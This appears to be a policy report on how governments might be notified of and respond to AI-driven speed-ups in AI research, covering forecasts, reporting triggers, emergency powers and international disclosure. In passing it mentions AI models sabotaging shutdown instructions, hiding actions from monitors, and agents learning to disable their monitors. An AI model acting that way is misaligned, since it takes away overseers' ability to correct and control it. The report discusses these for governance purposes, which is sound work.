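Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, has a simple model that predicts superintelligence in about a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as conditional on a "software-only singularity", in which better software keeps speeding up research without better hardware. The model therefore shows how quickly such a singularity might unfold, but assumes that it will happen. In other work, Davidson and three co-authors found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks those are or how much they would slow progress.

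IFP cites a slower forecast from a simple METR model, based on recent trends, in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. METR also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. IFP uses a trend in which this length doubles about every seven months. Chan and colleagues use a steeper trend since 2024, with a doubling about every three months, and project that models will complete projects that would take people several months by mid-2028. Task length grows about threefold a year on the first trend and 16-fold on the second, so the choice between them can move a forecast by years.

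The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's November report. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the group's model that predicted the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

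These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors reached their dates in several ways:

- Their detailed model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution, gives February 2027.
- A simple projection of research taste gives July or September 2027.
- A projection of the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- A projection of how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.

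The methods agree fairly well, but several rely on data from the same company. If METR's estimate turned out to be too high, most of the dates would move later. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they describe their explanation for the old model's failure as highly preliminary. A forecast that can change this much in three months shouldn't set the deadline for having a reporting system ready, but it is a good reason not to assume there are years to spare.

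### What might keep research slower

Chan and colleagues take these obstacles seriously: researchers have to test ideas on computers, and a test on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but the limited data available suggest that if they do, software improvements alone can't cause an explosion.

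Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers have partly got around this shortage in mathematics and coding, where a model can make many attempts and a computer can check which ones succeed. AI research also allows many quick checks, but progress in fields such as biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments.

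Training time is perhaps the most obvious obstacle to much faster progress. At ten times today's pace, two and a half years' worth of progress would have to happen during a single three-month training run. Developers would have to shorten the runs or get most of their gains by improving a model after its main training. Both are possible, but it is unclear how far either can go.

Some of the evidence from inside Anthropic is also weaker than it first appears. The 12-fold speed-up figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Slack. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the company's speed-up. Anthropic reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter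 of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Has AI progress sped up outside Anthropic?

As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up, whereas Anthropic had reported a steeper trend. The two organisations use similar methods but different tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation for the different results. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He would rely more on Anthropic's index because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. That seems right for a government interested in automated research, although Anthropic has more control over the index than an outsider would like.

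The choice of test has mattered before. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The pace did not change on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated on those conditions in training.

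The method for detecting a speed-up also has limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models and tests on a single scale, so it can compare models that were never run on the same tests. The paper shows that this method can detect a rapid acceleration, but it concentrates on the simple case of one sudden break in the trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. A company that automates research one task at a time would probably produce a gradual acceleration.

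Later data point more towards a speed-up, though its size is disputed. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, with models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

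Epoch's August finding was fair evidence against a general speed-up at the time, but it is no longer a good reason to think nothing has changed at the leading company. No one has measured anything close to a tenfold speed-up. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

### How quickly do governments react?

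The response to the attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how fast a government can move. After the public learned of the attack in July, California's Attorney General took at least two months to serve OpenAI with a subpoena and almost seven more weeks to sue. The state already had the power to investigate, and the case had a known victim and heavy press coverage. A confidential letter about faster research would come with none of that pressure, so officials might well take longer. If research is moving at double the normal pace, a developer makes four months' worth of progress in two months.

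New rules take longer still. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor first signed it. If AI progress were twice as fast as normal, a year's wait would allow two years' worth of progress, and at ten times the normal pace it would allow a decade's worth. Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, and want governments to prepare them before they are needed.

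Suppose a developer takes just under four months to notice and decide, as Anthropic may have done between 15 July and 10 November. Suppose also that its pace follows the formula from Chan and colleagues, so that it goes from double to tenfold in about seven and a half months.

- If the developer reports only in a quarterly summary, that can add another three months. The government would then hear about three weeks before the pace reached ten times the original.
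- If the developer reports within seven days, the government would have about three and a half months.

California needed at least two months just to issue a subpoena, so three weeks would be far too short. Three and a half months might be enough for a response that officials had planned in advance, but not for a new law. Both the three-week and the three-and-a-half-month figures come from a pessimistic case in which nothing slows the research down. If research stayed at double speed, even the quarterly summary would leave time to act, though the developer would be further ahead by then.

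### Earlier triggers and false alarms

The government could get notice sooner by requiring it before the pace doubles. By the same formula, a notice triggered at 1.5 times the old pace would arrive about three months earlier than one triggered at double. Replacing quarterly summaries with immediate notices would save as much time.

But a lower trigger produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer's pace has risen by 20% and will stay there. Someone estimates the pace once a quarter. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly what METR's published range implies.

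| Trigger | Chance that one estimate sets it off | Chance of at least one alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old pace | 16% | 50% |
| 2 times the old pace | 0.4% | 1.5% |

With the lower trigger, this developer would send an unnecessary notice about every other year. If five developers were in the same position, at least one would send an unnecessary notice almost every year. METR's full uncertainty is wider than the range used here, so real estimates would probably cause more false alarms with either trigger.

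Better measurement would not remove all false alarms. A company might really speed up by 50% because it had hired well or opened a new data centre, then return to its old pace. The notice would be accurate, but the danger the rule is meant to warn about would not follow. Such cases should be more common at lower triggers, because some speed-ups will pass 1.5 times the old pace without reaching 2 times.

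If a notice leads only to questions, three extra months are well worth one unnecessary notice every two years. But officials who had received several unnecessary notices might read the next one less carefully.

A law could use both triggers. An estimate above 1.5 would require the developer to send its figures monthly instead of quarterly, and an estimate above 2 would require a notice within days. Most false alarms would then lead only to some extra paperwork, and officials would already know the developer's figures when the more serious notice arrived.

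The duty could instead begin when a company expects its pace to double, as in Anthropic's policy. This could save more time than any change in the deadline, since nobody would have to wait for several models to confirm the trend. But the notice would then depend on the accuracy of the company's forecasts. Even specialists underestimated the acceleration in 2026, so this trigger could also come late.

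## What could a government do with the notice?

To act on a notice, a government needs legal power, expert staff who can judge what the notice means, and a plan. The US government is short of all three for the hypothetical developer's doubling. Its strongest tool is an export-control letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June, which took two released models offline within a day. A similar letter could block foreign employees' access to an unreleased model. But no federal or state AI law lets an official slow a company's research because it is going too fast.

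### Receiving a report and stopping the work

If a developer described the doubling in its quarterly summary to Cal OES, the office could not order the developer to pause. California's Attorney General could sue over a missing or misleading document, but a developer that reports honestly does not violate SB 53 by doubling its pace.

H.R. 9477, the House bill that comes closest to requiring a notice, would leave a similar gap in federal law. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that sent it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action. These limits are presumably meant to encourage candour, since a company that expects its report to lead to a lawsuit will write as little as possible.

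Under the bill's exceptions, officials could use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, and could pursue the company over the underlying conduct if they proved it from other evidence. They could also use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. This last exception would probably cover the hypothetical case. Companies would have to report automated research only if it had possible implications for security or safety, so the notice would contain much of the argument for using the exception.

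But the exception to the limit does not itself give officials any power. The Commerce Secretary could share the notice with intelligence agencies and other departments. The Secretary could also order "corrective action", but only to enforce the reporting duty, for example by making the company hand over missing records. Officials would need some other law to slow the research.

The limit could also hinder a sensible response. Suppose Commerce learned from several notices that AI was speeding up research across the industry, and wrote a rule to slow that research down. The companies could argue that the department was using their reports to regulate them. The department would reply that it was preventing a risk to national security, and a court might take months to decide. Congress could avoid this by stating in the bill that such rules count as preventing a risk.

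### Emergency orders

ARI's blueprint includes the power that H.R. 9477 lacks. Senior officials in named offices could temporarily halt development, internal deployment or release. They could also order particular safety measures or recall a model. The process would work like this:

1. The order takes effect immediately.
2. It lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
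3. If the government asks in time, the order stays in force while the court considers the case on a fast schedule. It lapses if the court has not ruled within a fixed period.
4. The court can uphold the order only if there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The usual appeals are available after that.

If the hypothetical developer sent its notice on day 4, officials could stop the research that afternoon, but they would have to be in court by day 7. Their case for imminent severe harm would be weak, because their evidence would be a secure, obedient model that had hurt nobody and was speeding up research.

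Another route in ARI's blueprint fits this case better. Every company's safety framework would have to address the risk of automated research and set out the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If a framework named a doubled pace as such a condition, officials could enforce it without proving an emergency. The blueprint would also halt further development or deployment while officials and a company disputed whether a safeguard was adequate. That rule might be too strong, because an official could stop a company just by starting a dispute.

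The FRONTIER Act also has an emergency power. Rep. Trahan's office says the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals. These orders would give officials much more time than ARI's 72 hours. However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, so the Secretary would have to find that the model was about to contribute to something like a biological attack, not just that it was speeding up research.

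The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July, would apply after something has gone wrong. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model that had, for example, sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hidden its actions from a monitor, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage that nobody intended. The bill's list of incidents does not include a doubling in the pace of research. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

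Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that does not comply. Before it demands measures against a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. This process would take longer than an emergency order in ARI's scheme, but the Commission would not have to show that harm was imminent or get a court's approval within days.

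### Washington's voluntary review

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in May, but called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The order that Trump signed on 2 June shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, according to R&D World (2026).

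The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

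The order would do little in the hypothetical case. A model could double the pace of research without reaching the NSA's threshold for hacking. Even if it did reach it, the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and the developer may not be planning one. Participation is also voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls this the order's main flaw because the order cannot bind a developer that is reckless or changes its mind about cooperating.

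### The Anthropic and OpenAI cases

Ten days after the order, the administration showed it could act without companies volunteering to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models.

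Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis. The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. It often sends such letters about computer chips, but Just Security found the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited two provisions:

- One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review finds this odd, since the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models had enabled.
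- The other is part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Someone who uses Claude over the internet never sees the model's weights or code, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the letter.

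S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or was required to. The department withdrew the restriction after 18 days, in a letter of 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, with no known legal order. On 26 June, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July. The Center, a liberal think tank, argues that the process was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.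 That is plausible, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The government finished its voluntary framework that month but had not published it by 13 October, as Conner (2026) notes in *The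 Many Open Questions*. Developers therefore could not look up whether automated research mattered to the reviewers.

### A model that is never released

Most of these powers concern who may use a model outside the company, which makes them a poor fit for one that stays inside.

| Power | In force in December 2026? | Does it reach a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Yes | Partly, through foreign employees who can access the weights |
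| Order of 2 June | Yes | Only if the developer volunteers it |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Disputed, and a recall from the market would not stop internal use elsewhere |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Probably not, because it covers companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
| ARI's emergency order | No | Yes |

An export-control letter might have a stronger legal basis against an internal model than it did against a public one. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. According to Harvard Law Review, a customer who types a question probably doesn't receive any technology, but an employee with access to the weights probably does. The June letter affected Anthropic's own staff. Two weeks later, some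 still could not use the company's most advanced models, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

Commerce could therefore disrupt the hypothetical developer's work, especially if many of its researchers were foreign. But this would be a clumsy way to pace research, because American researchers and the company's AI agents could carry on. With fewer people and just as many agents, AI would do a larger share of the work and people would check less of it. That could slow research while making it more dangerous.

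Anthropic complained about the June letter that no law defines when an agency can pull a model. According to the Miami Herald, it asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has also proposed giving regulators clear authority to block dangerous deployments. To cover the hypothetical case, that authority would have to include internal deployments.

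### Who would read the notice?

Before using any of these powers, officials would need to know whether the pace had doubled, whether AI was the cause, and whether the speed-up was likely to continue. METR needed 11 weeks to study those questions at Anthropic. In that time, a developer working at double speed would make as much progress as it used to make in about five months. Officials could probably give a first answer much sooner if they already had the developer's earlier figures and knew its staff.

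IFP wants CAISI to do this work and proposes a minimum budget of $84 million a year for 184 staff. That comes to about $457,000 per person, which would also have to pay for computing power and outside contractors. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has recommended a similar budget of $50 million to $100 million.

CAISI may already have more work than it can do. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein said it was an open question whether CAISI had the resources to review every model that might arrive within a 90-day window, since companies had released six in one recent three-month period. R&D World cites a count in which the typical gap between a leading company's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in 2026. A team that has to test a new release every few weeks will have little time for a confidential notice about a model with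 no release date.

IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. The order of 2 June gave the main jobs to other agencies. The NSA decides which models are covered, and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws. Commerce, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role in reviewing models. This leaves no agency in charge of automated research, though it may suit a policy about hacking. IFP would make Commerce the lead department for frontier AI, which would fit well with H.R. 9477 because the notices would go there.

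CAISI alone could not measure a US lead over foreign rivals. Its staff might establish that a US developer had doubled its pace without knowing whether a Chinese company had done the same. IFP proposes that the intelligence agencies form a joint unit to study Chinese AI companies, which could provide the missing information.

### Pacing as a plan

IFP considers the word "pacing" vague and proposes a more exact meaning. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds based on careful analysis. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power from that research to other work:

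- making AI models safer;
- strengthening society's defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered viruses;
- spreading existing AI more widely, by serving more customers and building new applications.

Setting the threshold in advance has a political advantage. People who think a runaway acceleration is impossible can agree to a rule that applies only if one begins, because they expect it never to apply.

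IFP doesn't specify how much a company should move, but a rough calculation shows the scale. In Anthropic's example, the pace of overall progress doubles while computing power for training keeps growing as before, which means methods are improving three times as fast. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumed, then cutting both by the same proportion slows the improvement in methods by that proportion.

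To return to its original pace, the hypothetical developer would have to move two-thirds of its research labour (human and AI) and experimental computing power to other work. A less demanding goal would be to stop the pace from rising from double to triple. By the same arithmetic, methods would be improving five times as fast as they originally did at triple the pace, so limiting that to three times as fast would mean moving 40% of the labour and computing power. This goal is closer to what IFP has in mind, since it expects AI might still improve much faster under pacing than it does today.

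Moving 40% of a research budget is a lot to ask of a company that is ahead. Some of the move could pay for itself, because serving customers earns money. CAISI could also fund some safety work, for instance by subsidising computing power for teams that study how to make models follow human intentions. But a company that expected its lead to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably refuse a modest subsidy. IFP's plan relies on incentives, so it would work best with a developer that already wanted to slow down and needed help.

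IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines before they are needed, with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and independent testers. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, how much human oversight automated research requires, less risky ways to pursue new capabilities, and how to move staff and computing power without ruining the company. IFP does not argue that automation already justifies pacing or ask anyone to commit to the guidelines. It thinks most of their value would come from making government and industry plan for the "day after" an explosion in capabilities.

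Planning before the notice arrives is worth doing even if the thresholds turn out to be wrong. In the pessimistic case, the pace goes from double to tenfold in about seven and a half months, and a government would have no time to start planning after the notice. Frazier and Rozenshtein make a similar point about AI-enabled cyberattacks, arguing that without an orderly process, the country would get whatever a White House under immense pressure could put together quickly. IFP's example of a poor response is a ban on new data centres, which would slow research but also take away computing power that could go to defence.

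### Could a government wait too long?

IFP treats pacing as an option that a government can use later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that the option may disappear. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. The August paper describes a system in which governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. It then lists 15 developments that could make such a system harder or impossible, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse.

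Several of those developments follow directly from automated research:

1. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. It is therefore much easier for a government to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control everyone who might run a copy.
2. Deleting the model would not reassure other states. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.
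3. Governments could restrict research by keeping track of the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier. That works far less well once AI can do the research.
4. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of the reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

Faster progress in training methods would leave governments less time before dangerous models could be trained on clusters too small to find reliably. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and governments can't reliably find clusters of 100 chips. Methods would have to become 1,000 times as efficient before someone could train the model on a cluster that small. That would take a little over six years if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, or about 20 months if it grew 60-fold a year. If methods improved twice as fast, those times would halve to about three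 years and ten months.

Barnett's argument implies that a notice on day 0 could already be late. The paper counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can substantially help to develop another model that could do catastrophic harm. The hypothetical developer's model might meet that definition, and it already exists by day 0. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends early steps that include mandatory reports on AI capabilities, with particular attention to automated research.

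The definition is very broad, however. A model that speeds up a large company's research may be much less useful to someone with a stolen copy and a hundred chips, who lacks the company's staff, data and computing power for experiments. Barnett thinks that models able to automate research could improve methods quickly just by running on a cluster of that size. Chan and colleagues regard the need for large experiments as one of the main uncertainties about an intelligence explosion. If large experiments are necessary, governments will keep some control after the first model able to automate research exists, because big data centres are hard to hide.

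Barnett's case for reporting doesn't depend on settling that dispute. A government that might want to restrain AI later needs to know when the relevant models are coming, and it would learn this sooner if the reporting trigger were set below a doubling of the pace of AI research. The paper's other early steps, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, would not stop anyone's research today.

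### What if the government is the danger?

Officials who receive a notice learn about a powerful model before the public or any rival company does. They could use that knowledge to reduce a company's destabilizing lead, or to take over that lead themselves. If they took it over, a president, a spy agency or an army would gain the advantage of an obedient model.

The Center for American Progress gives some domestic examples. An administration could secretly name one party's national committee a "trusted partner" and give it the newest model before an election while refusing the other party. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the secrecy that would allow them already exists. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership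 of the trusted partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

There is also evidence that the US government will punish a developer that tries to limit how the government uses its AI. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. A California court had earlier found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A developer that expected similar treatment would have a reason not to disclose a powerful internal model.

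The limits in H.R. 9477 would do little to protect the people a government might use a company's model against. They stop officials from using a notice to regulate or prosecute the company that filed it, but nothing in the bill stops an intelligence agency that receives the notice from asking for the model and using it for surveillance or hacking. The national security exception might even make that easier, since an agency could describe almost any such use as a response to a foreign threat.

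The main proposals for preventing abuse concern orders that restrict a model. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to issue such orders, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. ARI would confine the power to named officials and criteria set by law. IFP advises against creating any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Each of these proposals would have made the June letter to Anthropic harder to send or easier to challenge, but none would necessarily apply if the government left the model running and used it.

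A reporting law could close that gap by allowing agencies to use a notice to assess or reduce a risk, but not to acquire or operate the model unless another law permitted it and someone outside the agency, such as a court, had approved. Congress could check that agencies followed this rule only if both parties knew about the notices. If one party controlled both chambers, only two of the ten members whom the Secretary must inform under H.R. 9477 would come from the other party. Adding the senior minority member of each of the six committees would give the minority party eight of sixteen.

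The danger of misuse is a weaker argument against notices because the administration intervened with Anthropic and OpenAI in June without any law that required them to report, and it could do so again. But intervention would be harder to detect if the model were secret. Millions of customers noticed when Fable 5 went offline, whereas nobody outside the government and the developer would notice if an agency began using a model the public had never heard of. The government could publish, after a short delay, that it had restricted or obtained a model and which law it had relied on, while keeping the developer's figures confidential.

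## Should other governments be told?

A notice to the US government could help it manage a company that had pulled ahead. All other states would face the same lead without any information about it, and if the notice leaked, they would also learn that the US government had known and kept quiet. None of the main international proposals of 2026 would require a state to tell others that AI research inside its borders had sped up.

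The case for telling allies early is fairly strong. Telling a rival could prevent panic or cause it, depending on what the rival already fears and what else it learns at the same time.

### Who would hear of it today?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, probably has the best access of any foreign agency. It has tested some American models before release since 2024. But the memorandums that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the British government in 2025 are voluntary, and neither sets a level of automation at which the company must notify the government.

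On 29 November 2026 the institute's leaders wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about AI that helps to build AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two of the figures in their letter. Anthropic had said that AI led 26% of its research and development, and OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic's figure was already public. Neither figure shows that the institute receives private data on the pace of research, though it may know more than it put in a letter meant for publication.

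Burnham also telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The calls may have told him more than any formal channel would. They worked because both companies were already in the news, whereas nobody would think to call the hypothetical developer.

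Ten governments with national AI institutes, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, belong to a network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. China is not a member. IFP wants the network to agree on guidelines for automated research and on ways to verify them. It also wants the network to work with China's institute. Shared methods would help officials in one country understand a notice from another, but IFP does not propose that members alert each other.

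The EU's AI Office is the only foreign body with a legal claim to information from an American developer, and it is unclear whether that claim covers a model used only internally.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration planned a new dialogue on AI risk for September 2026. In August, IFP hoped the two sides would use it to align their guidelines for automated research and discuss verification technology. Both steps would make it easier for each government to believe a later notice from the other, but neither step would require them to give notice.

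If the hypothetical developer told only the US government, the EU might eventually receive a report, the UK government would hear if the company chose to tell it, and the Chinese government would receive no official notice.

### When would the news calm a rival?

Suppose Washington has the notice and is deciding whether to pass it to Beijing. Chinese officials already have some estimate of the American lead, and they will act on it even if it is wrong. IFP put the lead at about eight months in August. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best public models. A comparison of public models leaves out internal ones, so it might show no change while a doubled pace of American progress widened the real gap.

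A government that fears such a gap has several options besides trying to catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. But this only works if states can see what their rivals are doing. A state that can't tell an ordinary project from a dangerous one may miss the dangerous one or attack the ordinary one.

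A calculation shows how a notice could change the decision whether to sabotage. Suppose Chinese planners score the harm from a decisive American lead at 100 and the harm to China from sabotage, including retaliation, at 10, and think sabotage would work half the time. Sabotage then looks worthwhile to them if they put the chance of a decisive lead above 20%, since at 20% the expected harm it prevents is 20% × 50% × 100 = 10.

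- Before any news, they put the chance at 15% and hold back.
- A bare notice that the pace has doubled raises their estimate to 30%, and sabotage now looks worthwhile.
- If rumours had already pushed their estimate to 40%, the same notice might lower it to 30%. They would be less afraid, but still above the line.
- If the notice came with evidence that the developer had moved much of its computing power to other work, their estimate might fall to 10%.

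The numbers are invented, and no government decides this neatly. But telling a rival government about a growing lead will reassure it only if it had feared something worse, or if it is also given a reason to expect the lead to stop growing.

A standing agreement could help even when there is nothing to report. Suppose the Chinese government thinks there is a 10% chance of a doubling in any quarter. If it trusts the US government to report nine doublings out of ten, a quarter without a notice reduces that chance to about 1%. If it expects only three in ten to be reported, the chance falls only to about 7%. The US government can't credibly promise the higher rate while US developers are free not to tell it about doublings.

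The danger of a race is harder to remove. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The teams took more risk the more they knew about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is only just behind has a lot to gain by taking fewer precautions. The model is very simple, and its teams can't negotiate or inspect each other. Still, it suggests that the exact size of a small lead is among the worst things to tell a competitor.

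Sharing information about hazards could make both the United States and China safer without revealing how fast American research is going. For example, if agents at an American company learned to disable their monitors, a warning could help a Chinese company that might face the same problem a few months later.

### The case for secrecy

The risk of theft is the best reason not to tell other governments. IFP says that well-resourced state hackers can already steal a model's weights and that AI companies can't currently prevent it. If an American company built a model that could fully automate AI research, IFP expects foreign adversaries to make stealing it a priority, because they could use it to automate their own research. From a notice, they would learn that such a model existed and roughly when it was built. One successful theft could erase most of the American lead and make a second country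 a source of the same danger.

Secrecy may also make it easier to slow down. A developer that is well ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety, but a rival that knew about the pause might see a chance to overtake. Anthropic makes a similar point about a joint pause, saying that the incentive to cheat is enormous because whoever carries on could take the lead.

IFP goes further and argues for lengthening the American lead. It thinks tighter controls on chips and on the copying of models could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case, giving the US more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. That may be true, but a two-year lead would also be much more frightening to the country that is behind.

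### The case for disclosure

These secrets often become public. More than two dozen people talked to Axios about unreleased models. Anthropic announced its doubling in a share prospectus, and Chinese news outlets had covered both its earlier warning to investors and the 26% figure. Silence from Washington hides little about the overall pace at a company as closely watched as Anthropic. Secrecy does protect the methods, the security arrangements and any model that nobody has mentioned yet, but a short notice could leave all of those out.

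If a rival learns of a lead from a spy or a leak, it gets no reassurance and may take the silence as evidence of bad intentions. OpenAI made a related argument in December 2025, when it described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Disclosure could also encourage other governments to share similar information. The United States would badly want to know if a Chinese developer doubled its pace, and China is unlikely to agree to report that unless the United States does the same.

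Allies have a simpler claim to be told. Many of their companies and agencies depend on American models, and the export-control letter of June showed that Washington could cut off their citizens overnight. They also have something to contribute, since American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries. Some are already worried. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said when announcing an expert group on AI in foreign and security policy that AI's effect on the international balance of power had received too little attention compared with its effect on work and the economy (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*).

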